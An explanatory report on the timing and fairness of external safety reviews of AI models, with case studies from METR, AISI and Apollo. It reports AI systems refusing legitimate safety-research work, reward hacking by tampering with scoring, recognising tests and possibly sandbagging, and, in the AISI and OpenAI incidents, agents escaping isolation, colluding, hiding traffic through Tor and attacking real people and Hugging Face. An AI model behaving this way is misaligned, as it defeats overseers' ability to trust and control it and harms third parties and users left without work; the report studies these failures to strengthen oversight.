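# Review periods, response deadlines and fairness in external safety reviews of AI systems

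## External safety reviews, their two deadlines and what fairness requires

In an external safety review, people who do not work for an AI developer examine one of its systems or its safety practices. They may check whether a language model can help a user write attack software or make a biological weapon, whether its safeguards withstand people who try to break them, or whether the company followed its own rules before a release. Some reviews take place in the weeks before a model goes on sale, while others examine products the public already uses.

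An external safety review has two time limits. The *review period* runs from when the reviewer gets access to when the report is due. The *response period* is the time the developer has to answer, correct or contest the findings before anyone publishes or acts on them. A review period that is too short may lead the reviewer to miss a danger or report a weak result too confidently, while too short a response period may leave mistakes about the developer uncorrected. Lengthening either period delays the outcome, including for many people who are waiting for it but have no part in the review.

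### Who reviews AI systems from outside

Contracted evaluators are private organisations that examine a model under an agreement with its developer. They reach their own findings, but the developer decides whether to release the model. METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have worked with OpenAI under such agreements. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says such work is meant to confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement expertise. The contract determines what an evaluator can demand. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the parties usually negotiate these contracts one by one, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's authors work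 at METR and Apollo Research, so they know the contracts at first hand and also have an interest in better ones. OpenAI has disclosed some of the confidentiality and publication terms it uses.

Government institutes do similar testing with public money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both tested models before release by agreement with the developers. OpenAI has also worked with CAISI to find security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An institute cannot forbid a release under arrangements like these, but Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by the two institutes that found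 safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

Independent researchers have no contract with the developer, and most test what any customer can use. Some apply to test unreleased models, which OpenAI invited outside researchers to do in *Early access for safety testing*. Independent researchers can't demand anything from the company, but they choose when to publish. They also run a legal risk, because terms of service that companies wrote to deter misuse can expose a good-faith tester to a suspended account or a lawsuit. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which many speakers asked for "safe harbors", meaning legal and technical protection for such testers. One of them, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, had earlier worked as a penetration tester, someone companies hire to break into their software.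 Penetration testers have rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when. Carlini had no such rules for flaws in AI models, and he was unsure whom to notify when a flaw affected both the developer and every business that had built on its model.

Regulators are the only reviewers in this group who can compel and punish companies. For example, under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require companies that provide general-purpose models to hand over information, and it can fine them.

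People disagree about how to divide the work between public and private bodies. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of it under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and retain enough specialists and to keep up with the industry, and that spreading the work prevents any one institution from holding too much power over AI. They concede that a purely private system would be inadequate, because someone has to accredit auditors and penalise negligent ones.

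### One review from start to finish

The review period starts when the developer gives the reviewer access. In the better reviews done today, according to Brundage and colleagues, the reviewer has access to several versions of the model through its API for a few weeks. The reviewer can also read the model's written reasoning, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and see a limited amount of internal information. Brundage and colleagues estimate that such a review costs $300,000 to $600,000, but call the estimate very uncertain.

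The version that reviewers test matters because developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch. A *checkpoint*, or saved version of a model, may therefore differ from the version released. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on their safety practices, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. If they had seen only the early checkpoints, their findings might not have applied to the released model.

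Setup comes next and uses up review time. The reviewer has to connect test software, check that the model runs properly inside it and find out what the access includes. Brundage and colleagues ask developers to supply computing power, technical support and prompt answers to questions. In a three-week review, waiting two days for an answer is a significant loss of time.

Much of the effort in testing goes into *elicitation*, the prompting, tooling and tuning needed to bring out what a model can do. A model might fail to find the flaw in a program when asked in a single chat message, but succeed when given a copy of the program to run, a debugger and fifty attempts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. In this example, that approach would have shown only the failure.

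Elicitation is the main reason the length of a review affects what it can establish. One working demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but a conclusion that it cannot depends on how thoroughly the reviewer searched for the ability. Brundage and colleagues say that a review of a few weeks will not detect capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation. For a negative result, they therefore suggest stating only that the reviewer found no evidence of the ability in three weeks, using this kind of access.

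The review period ends when the reviewer has to report, usually by delivering a draft, and the response period begins when the developer receives it. Accuracy review and redaction then happen at the same time. In an *accuracy review*, the developer looks for factual errors, such as a wrong version number or a safeguard that the reviewer wrongly assumed was switched on. *Redaction* is the removal of confidential material before publication. Either can become a way to pressure the reviewer to soften the conclusion, so Brundage and colleagues want the developer to comment only at defined points, and want its objections recorded next to the reviewer's answers. Unresolved disputes would go to arbitration.

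The response period ends at publication. The findings may appear in the reviewer's own report, in the developer's *system card*, or in both. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the card for its o1 model contains results from Apollo Research's tests for scheming and METR's tests of autonomous work. OpenAI includes such findings "where possible and relevant", so the developer decides which ones appear. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit outside evaluators' methods and sometimes their names. They propose that the audited company's board receive the full report and that the public receive a summary the auditor has attested to be fair.

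Follow-up is the least developed stage. If the developer fixes a flaw, someone should check the fix. Models also change after release, so a conclusion about one version can be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion lapse when the model, its safeguards or the way customers reach it changes materially. They report that companies frequently update systems without giving reviewers access to reassess them.

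When the launch date is fixed, giving the developer more time to respond leaves reviewers less time to test. If reviewers get access 15 business days before launch, and setup takes three days, writing three and the developer's check two, seven days remain for testing. Giving the developer a full week, or five business days, would leave only four.

### What a fair procedure contains

Two old maxims sum up what fairness requires under the common law before a decision-maker reaches an adverse finding about someone. The decision-maker must hear the other side (*audi alteram partem*), and no one may be a judge in their own cause. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, is a compact modern version. It entitles every person to impartial and fair handling of their affairs within a reasonable time, to a hearing before the authority takes any individual measure that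 would affect them adversely, to access to their file, and to reasons for the decision. One can draw five elements of fairness from these sources, and each has a counterpart in an AI review.

Notice means that the developer learns the case against it in enough detail to respond. For example, a reviewer might report that a named checkpoint, with its filters off, wrote working attack code in four of ten attempts. Engineers can check that finding, whereas "the model is unsafe" is too vague to answer.

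Giving the developer access to the evidence is harder. To contest a finding, the developer would want the prompts, the model's outputs and the scoring. But a reviewer who hands over the test questions may never be able to use them again, because the developer could train the next model on them. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues ask companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Article 41 similarly requires access to the file to respect confidentiality and professional and business secrecy. Some developers will therefore have to answer findings without seeing all the evidence.

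To have a real chance to answer, a developer needs enough time to reproduce a result and must be able to reply before publication, while the reviewer can still change the report.

The fourth element is an impartial reviewer. AI evaluators could easily be biased in the developer's favour, because they depend on developers for access and sometimes for money, whereas the usual fear in court is of a judge biased against one party. Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on the result and would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under review. They note that other fields consider an audit firm's independence threatened when 10 or 15% of its annual fees come from a single client, and that AI auditors may be unable to stay under such a limit because the field has so few clients.

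Finally, the reviewer gives a reasoned result that sets out the evidence, explains how it leads to the conclusion, and responds to the developer's objections. Without these reasons, nobody can tell whether the developer's reply affected the result.

### How much procedure a case needs

A full hearing for every disputed sentence would be excessive. The best-known method for deciding how much procedure fairness requires comes from the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. Eldridge had received payments since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to tell him it had tentatively found that his disability had ended. The letter gave reasons and offered him reasonable time to send more information. He disputed one point in writing, and the benefits stopped. He then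 sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing with oral evidence before the payments ended, as the Court had required for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

The Court, with two justices dissenting, ruled against him. Due process, it said, requires a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", and what that involves depends on three factors:

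1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the first factor, disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and a claimant who won later would receive back pay. An oral hearing would have done little to reduce error, because the decision rested mainly on medical reports, which could be disputed in writing. Holding a hearing on demand in every case would also have been costly. Written notice, the evidence and a chance to reply in writing were therefore enough before benefits stopped, with a full hearing available afterwards.

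The reasoning amounts to a rough comparison. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong decision, *d* the amount by which an extra safeguard lowers the probability of one, and *C* the burden of the safeguard, including delay. The safeguard is worth having when *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. The Court gave no such formula, and nobody can measure *d* precisely, but the comparison is still useful for sorting cases. A short accuracy check is a small burden and catches wrong version numbers, so nearly every review should have one. A finding that a company misled the public about its safety tests could do the company far more damage, so it justifies fuller access to the evidence and more time to reply.

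*Mathews v. Eldridge* fits AI reviews badly in two ways. Eldridge could have recovered his money, but nobody can fully undo a mistaken public report that a model is dangerous, or a launch delay it causes. This is a reason for more procedure before publication. The test's second factor also covers only errors against the private party. A safety reviewer can also err by clearing a dangerous system, and the harm then falls on outsiders. The *Mathews* test includes that harm only as part of the government's interest, where it is easy to undercount.

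Eldridge could not personally read the medical reports in his file, but any representative he chose could, even a friend. Similarly, where test questions have to stay secret, a person both sides trust could read the evidence on the developer's behalf.

### Whom these rules bind, and who pays for delay

These legal duties fall on public authorities. Article 41 applies to the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the European Union, and the US Supreme Court was interpreting limits on "governmental decisions". A regulator that fines a developer has to follow rules of this kind. METR or a university researcher owes the developer only what a contract, general law such as defamation, or professional norms require. Government institutes that test by agreement are in between, because they are public bodies but a test report alone takes nothing away from the developer. Due process may therefore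 have little to protect until another authority acts on the report.

In private reviews, the parties have to write fairness into their agreements, for the reviewer as well as the developer. A developer that grants four days of testing and then asks for three weeks to comment is being unfair to the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues ask that auditors get adequate time to design, carry out and analyse their tests, and that independent mediators settle disputes over access quickly. If a company refuses access without good reason, they would let the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

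Delay by either side also affects the public, in ways that depend on when the review takes place. Before a release, extra days hold back a product that may be useful but expose no customers to its flaws. After a release, people keep using the system while the developer prepares its answer, so a long response period can prolong the harm the reviewer found. A long period also gives a developer with a weak case a reason to reply slowly, which is why Brundage and colleagues want any arbitration to proceed without significantly delaying the audit.

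## Testing by outsiders in days or weeks, before and after release

Outside reviews of new AI models have usually lasted between three working days and three weeks, judging by the cases where the developer or reviewer published the length. Brundage and colleagues describe good current practice as a few weeks of access, which is near the top of that range.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects many of the published figures. Miclchen did the research with an AI model, made spot checks and corrections, and advises anyone who needs verified information to consult the original documents. The collection omits models without a published testing period, so it may not represent the industry. In the table below, some entries for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 come directly from the developers' system cards.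 The other entries rely on miclchen's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports.

| Model and release | Reviewer | Review period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
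| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, by OpenAI's count | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks, by METR's count | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, British and American government institutes | Not stated | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | miclchen |
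| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least two to three days of attacks on the model | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | Anthropic |
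| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days, from 2 to 9 April | miclchen |

The collection ends with GPT-5.5, so it omits later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Their absence is not evidence that the developers kept the outside testing periods secret.

Some of these figures cover the days a reviewer had access, while others cover the days of work. OpenAI said METR's work on o3 took 15 days, while METR said it took three weeks. Both may be right, since three weeks contain 15 working days, but OpenAI did not specify whether it was counting working days.

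The time between first access and launch can also be longer than the time available for testing. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August. It shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them before launch.

### Reports that the time is shrinking

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI was also putting fewer resources into tests and into reducing the risks it found (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Evaluators had six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023, but some now had less than a week, according to City AM's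 *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which takes the word "reckless" from a current tester.

According to miclchen, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before launching GPT-4 but did not state how long their access lasted. In a six-month programme where people come and go, one expert may have had no more time than METR had with o3.

The published periods have not fallen steadily either. METR had 6 to 12 days for the o1 models and 7 for GPT-4.5, then two to three weeks for each of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But AISI's time with Anthropic's Opus models fell from 8 days in November 2025 to three working days in February 2026. These are too few cases, from too few companies, to establish an industry-wide trend.

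When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring and handling severe risks. o3 and o4-mini were the first models OpenAI launched under that version.

Testers made similar complaints in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, the week after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test. Some said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a usage limit stopped them from running large evaluations in the time they had. The published periods end in April 2026, so they can't be used to check this account.

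Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short and access is limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. If he is right, the evaluators who know most about short reviews have a reason not to complain about them in signed reports, which would make the problem look smaller there than in press interviews.

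### METR's test of o3

METR estimates an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task that the system can complete without help half the time. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's work, the time horizon was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both models did better than any other public model METR had tested, and better than METR had projected from earlier trends.

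To work on such tasks, a model needs a *scaffold*, software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and lets the model continue. In a passage quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said that its evaluation of o3 had been relatively short and had used only simple scaffolds, and that more elicitation could produce higher scores.

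Its estimate of an hour and a half is therefore better read as a floor than as o3's limit. Suppose that o3 completed 40% of two-hour tasks, and that a better scaffold, which made it check its work before submitting, turned a quarter of the failures into successes. The success rate would rise to 55%, and the time horizon would then exceed two hours, although the model itself had not changed. (The percentages are invented for the example.)

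METR had run into this difficulty the year before. In its summary of the o1 tests, METR said that o1-mini and o1-preview did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but that it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. This was because METR had stopped while further work was still improving performance. A small amount of work on the scaffold had already improved it substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

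METR needed only a few weeks to catch o3 cheating. It detected *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, in about 1% of all attempts. One test asked the model to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster. In 5 of 24 experiments, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timing functions with ones that recorded implausibly short times. METR counted successful hacks as failures when it calculated the time horizon. More weeks of testing might have changed the estimated frequency, but not the finding that o3 could do this.

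METR noticed no sign of *sandbagging*, where a model hides its full abilities, but the model's outputs would not necessarily reveal sandbagging. METR did not think the results indicated a significant catastrophic risk. Even so, it said that testing capabilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risk, and it suggested testing models during development too.

Outside assessors of o3 received the launch candidates as well as earlier checkpoints, but OpenAI described METR's work as an evaluation of the earlier checkpoints. The published numbers may therefore come from slightly different models than the ones customers received.

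OpenAI also gave METR some internal results and helped METR interpret its own. It gave more help with GPT-5. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR had been unable to settle that question from o3's outputs. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. However, the GPT-5 review was also among the longest in the table, so one cannot credit the improvement to access alone.

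### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days before Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026. AISI wanted to see whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it for that work internally. Anthropic published AISI's conclusions in the system card, including comparisons with two earlier Claude models.

AISI found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. It was also less likely to mention being evaluated, doing so in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of the others. But it was better at recognising evaluations. When AISI asked it to pick out which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models.

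The three days of testing produced a useful result. Anthropic found a similar fall in refusals with its own prompts, from around 60% to 14%, so the result does not depend on one team's test. After AISI complained about refusals by the earlier models, Anthropic reproduced them and tried to reduce them in Opus 4.6, so a finding that comes too late to change one model can still help improve the next.

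AISI was more careful about the absence of sabotage, warning that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was highly confident of not being caught. AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and the model might have behaved differently because it recognised them as tests. The published summary does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot work out how rare sabotage would have to be to escape notice.

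Apollo Research reached no conclusion about the same model. It received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before launch. Anthropic did not say how long the access lasted, and miclchen reports that Apollo has indicated it had less time than these dates suggest.

In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often stated that it might be in an evaluation. This weakened the reassuring result, because a model that has noticed a test may behave well only during the test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment.

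Apollo co-wrote and endorsed the summary that Anthropic published. In it, the two organisations said that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model. Anthropic added that the work was inconclusive and that the company was still interested in testing with Apollo and others.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had buried the missing assessment as a procedural footnote when it should have been an alarm. The charge of burying it is unfair, because the episode has its own section in the system card and the wording makes clear that it was not a pass. The claim that it should have been an alarm has more force, because Anthropic released the model without the assessment.

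Anthropic's experiments give some support to Apollo's caution. Its researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that are associated with being tested, then repeated several behavioural tests. Suppressing one of these patterns moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the company's automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. But the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

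Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 might assist misuse more readily in realistic conditions than its evaluations suggested. It also offered a more innocent explanation, that assessing whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. An outside evaluator could not run this experiment without access to the model's internal activity, even in a longer review.

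The two outside teams also seem to disagree about how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated. AISI found that it seldom did, while Apollo found that it often did. They ran different tests and may have used different checkpoints, and their published summaries do not resolve the difference.

### What extra days buy

AISI's worry about rare sabotage can be quantified. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no such event in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still plausible after *n* runs with no such event. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, *np* ≈ 3 and the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

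If each run lasts eight hours and ten go at once, day and night, reviewers can complete 30 runs a day. If setup takes three days, a five-day review leaves two days for testing, or 60 runs. If all 60 are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends 20 business days for most evaluations, which is 28 calendar days. That leaves 25 days for testing, or 750 runs, and lowers the bound to 0.4% if all are clean. The longer review takes 5.6 times as long but allows 12.5 times as many runs, because setup takes three days in both.

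| Length of review | Setup | Runs | Upper bound after no events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Half a day | 75 | 4% |
| 5 days | 3 days | 60 | 5% |
| 5 days | Half a day | 135 | 2.2% |
| 28 days | 3 days | 750 | 0.4% |
| 28 days | Half a day | 825 | 0.36% |

A reviewer who needs three days of setup can't complete any runs in a three-day review. Reducing setup to half a day more than halves the bound on the rate in a five-day review, but makes almost no difference in a 28-day review. If a reviewer with three days of setup could run only two tests at once instead of ten, a five-day review would yield 12 runs, too few to rule out a rate of 20%.

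METR saw reward hacking in about 1% of o3's attempts. If a behaviour occurs in exactly 1% of independent runs, a reviewer with 60 runs has a 55% chance of missing it altogether, while a reviewer with 750 runs has about a one in 1,900 chance. Even a rate at the lower bound, 0.4%, could cause harm at scale, since it would mean 4,000 events in a million runs.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, the scenarios resemble real use, and the model does not change during the review. The reviewer also has to notice the event when it happens, and 750 eight-hour runs produce 6,000 hours of activity to check.

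Most importantly, the calculation assumes adequate elicitation. If a scaffold keeps crashing before the model reaches the dangerous step, 750 failures show only that the scaffold is bad. More runs make the bound more precise, but it still applies only to the model with that scaffold. For a model like Opus 4.6, which often recognises tests, the bound would also apply only to behaviour in tests.

Extra time is therefore more useful if the reviewer spends some of it on better methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolds for the model or repeat failed runs, and can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. It also points out that evaluators with time to repeat tests are less likely to overstate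 a danger.

### The case for shorter reviews

Developers can answer that a reviewer with a ready-made set of tests does not need a month. They are partly right, since a shorter setup helps most when the review is short. For example, AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, and its comparisons with earlier models gave clear results. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators can use existing tools and public benchmarks to find some weaknesses and roughly estimate capabilities quickly. They add that short reviews help developers meet release dates and don't occupy their staff for long.

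Existing tests become less useful as models become more capable. Apollo already had ways of testing for misalignment, but Opus 4.6 so often recognised that it was being tested that the results meant little. Axios reports that many leading models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the scores no longer distinguish them. New tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a client wanted a harder test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and a longer review would not cover that expense.

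Developers can also point out that they test models throughout training, which an outside team that arrives a week before launch cannot do. While training Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated dangerous-capability tests on successive snapshots and looked for tasks on which a later version did markedly worse, a possible sign of sandbagging. It found eight such tasks among about 200 and had specific, harmless explanations for six. It suspected ordinary variation in behaviour in the other two, but did not clearly understand the cause.

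An outside review is still needed when a company has run its own tests, because one purpose of the review is to check whether the company's account is right. Internal tests are more useful when the company shares them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer who cannot offer more time could partly compensate with more information or deeper access. For example, an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words learns more from each run and needs fewer runs.

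The same authors warn that an evaluator with very little time cannot use much extra information, and that one kind of access does not generally substitute for another. These points are compatible because probabilities from each run save time immediately, whereas a large set of internal test reports first takes time to read.

Developers have a stronger argument against long reviews, which is that the testing has to start on an early checkpoint. A month of testing before launch begins while the model is still changing, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the version tested may differ too much from the one released. If it does, the developer could fairly object that a finding concerns a model nobody will use, and a reassuring result would be equally open to doubt.

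The Opus 4.6 review suggests a way around this. AISI did its main work on an early snapshot and later confirmed to Anthropic that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model too. In a longer review, reviewers could do the same by reserving the last days for the release version. In the example above, two days would be enough for 60 runs, because the reviewer would already have finished the setup.

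Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued in a post that Axios quoted that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. On this view, outsiders should test models during training. That would spread the work over a longer period without delaying the release, but the model would keep changing while reviewers tested it.

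### AISI's runs of July 2026

An evaluation run outside the weeks before a launch can be scheduled to suit the research question. AISI ran one in July 2026 to compare an existing *cyber range*, a simulated network for testing attacks, with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to help get it approved, but a human maintainer refused.

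AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. The tested configurations were not commercially available, so the results apply to these models under permissive conditions, not to the products as customers use them.

The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. Over the following hours and days, they reviewed the full set of runs using automated scans and expert reading. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the earliest actions may have gone unnoticed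 for up to three days.

The 122 runs were unevenly divided between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, which was a single run. If AISI had stopped halfway through its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had about an even chance of seeing no unauthorised action.

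The clean results for the other five models are also weak evidence, because those models had just under nine runs each on average. The 3/*n* rule is too rough for samples this small, but the exact calculation shows that nine clean, independent runs rule out only rates above about 28%. The evaluation could therefore have missed behavior like Mythos 5's in one of these models.

The runs were probably not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed there was no legitimate solution. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was in other conditions. The percentages above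 are poor estimates of what the models would do elsewhere.

AISI published its post and a technical report on 4 August, one week after the alert, according to Stratfor's *Cyber* (2026). It had already told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It does not say in the post whether Anthropic and OpenAI saw a draft or how long they had to comment, only that it was continuing to work with both on the investigation.

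AISI published within a week, which warned other evaluators quickly, but some questions were still open. In the technical report, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people, and that to the best of its knowledge no real-world harm had resulted. It planned an independent review by METR but had not yet settled the scope when it published. AISI needed this outside check as much as the developers did, since it had designed the evaluation, allowed the internet access and investigated the result.

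## METR's reviews inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Most outside evaluators test a model remotely, through its API. In 2026, METR also sent people to work on site at two developers. In March, one of its researchers was at Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. In July and August, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face.

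Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call such a review an *embedded assessment*. Outsiders get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually on its premises. They argue that this suits sensitive material because the developer can control what visitors take away. Visitors can also question engineers directly and follow up unexpected findings while they are there, so a day on the premises may be more useful than a day of remote testing.

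### Three weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally for signs of severe misbehaviour. The METR researcher took the place of an agent and spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of this monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that the researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses. The researcher may have missed others, even in the part tested.

METR used the work as evidence in its first Frontier Risk Report, which it labelled February to March 2026 and published on 19 May. The report assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission, and whether the companies could find and stop them. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and collected unpublished information, including how staff use agents and how the companies monitor those agents.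 The companies also stated that they had not deliberately trained their models' written reasoning to look legible, which matters because monitoring often depends on reading that reasoning.

METR describes a test from the inside only at Anthropic, so its account of monitoring at the other three companies seems to rest mainly on what they told it. It had better evidence of past misbehaviour, which came from several sources. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR drew these from public documents, private reports by the companies and cheating in its own tests.

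METR gave each company a private report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in public. This power lets a company weaken a conclusion without changing it, by withholding the evidence that would persuade a reader. The approvals also take time. Even if METR finished its tests on March 31, analysis, writing and negotiation together took another seven weeks before publication.

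METR considers this kind of periodic, company-wide review more promising than a review of a single model at launch. It also says its access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. METR is judging its own work here, but its view is plausible because a team with no launch date to meet can wait for a company's answers.

### What OpenAI asked METR to investigate

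The OpenAI review investigated a past incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a known software flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms on 29 July, and the team started work that evening. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they had permission to answer:

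1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI mean to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

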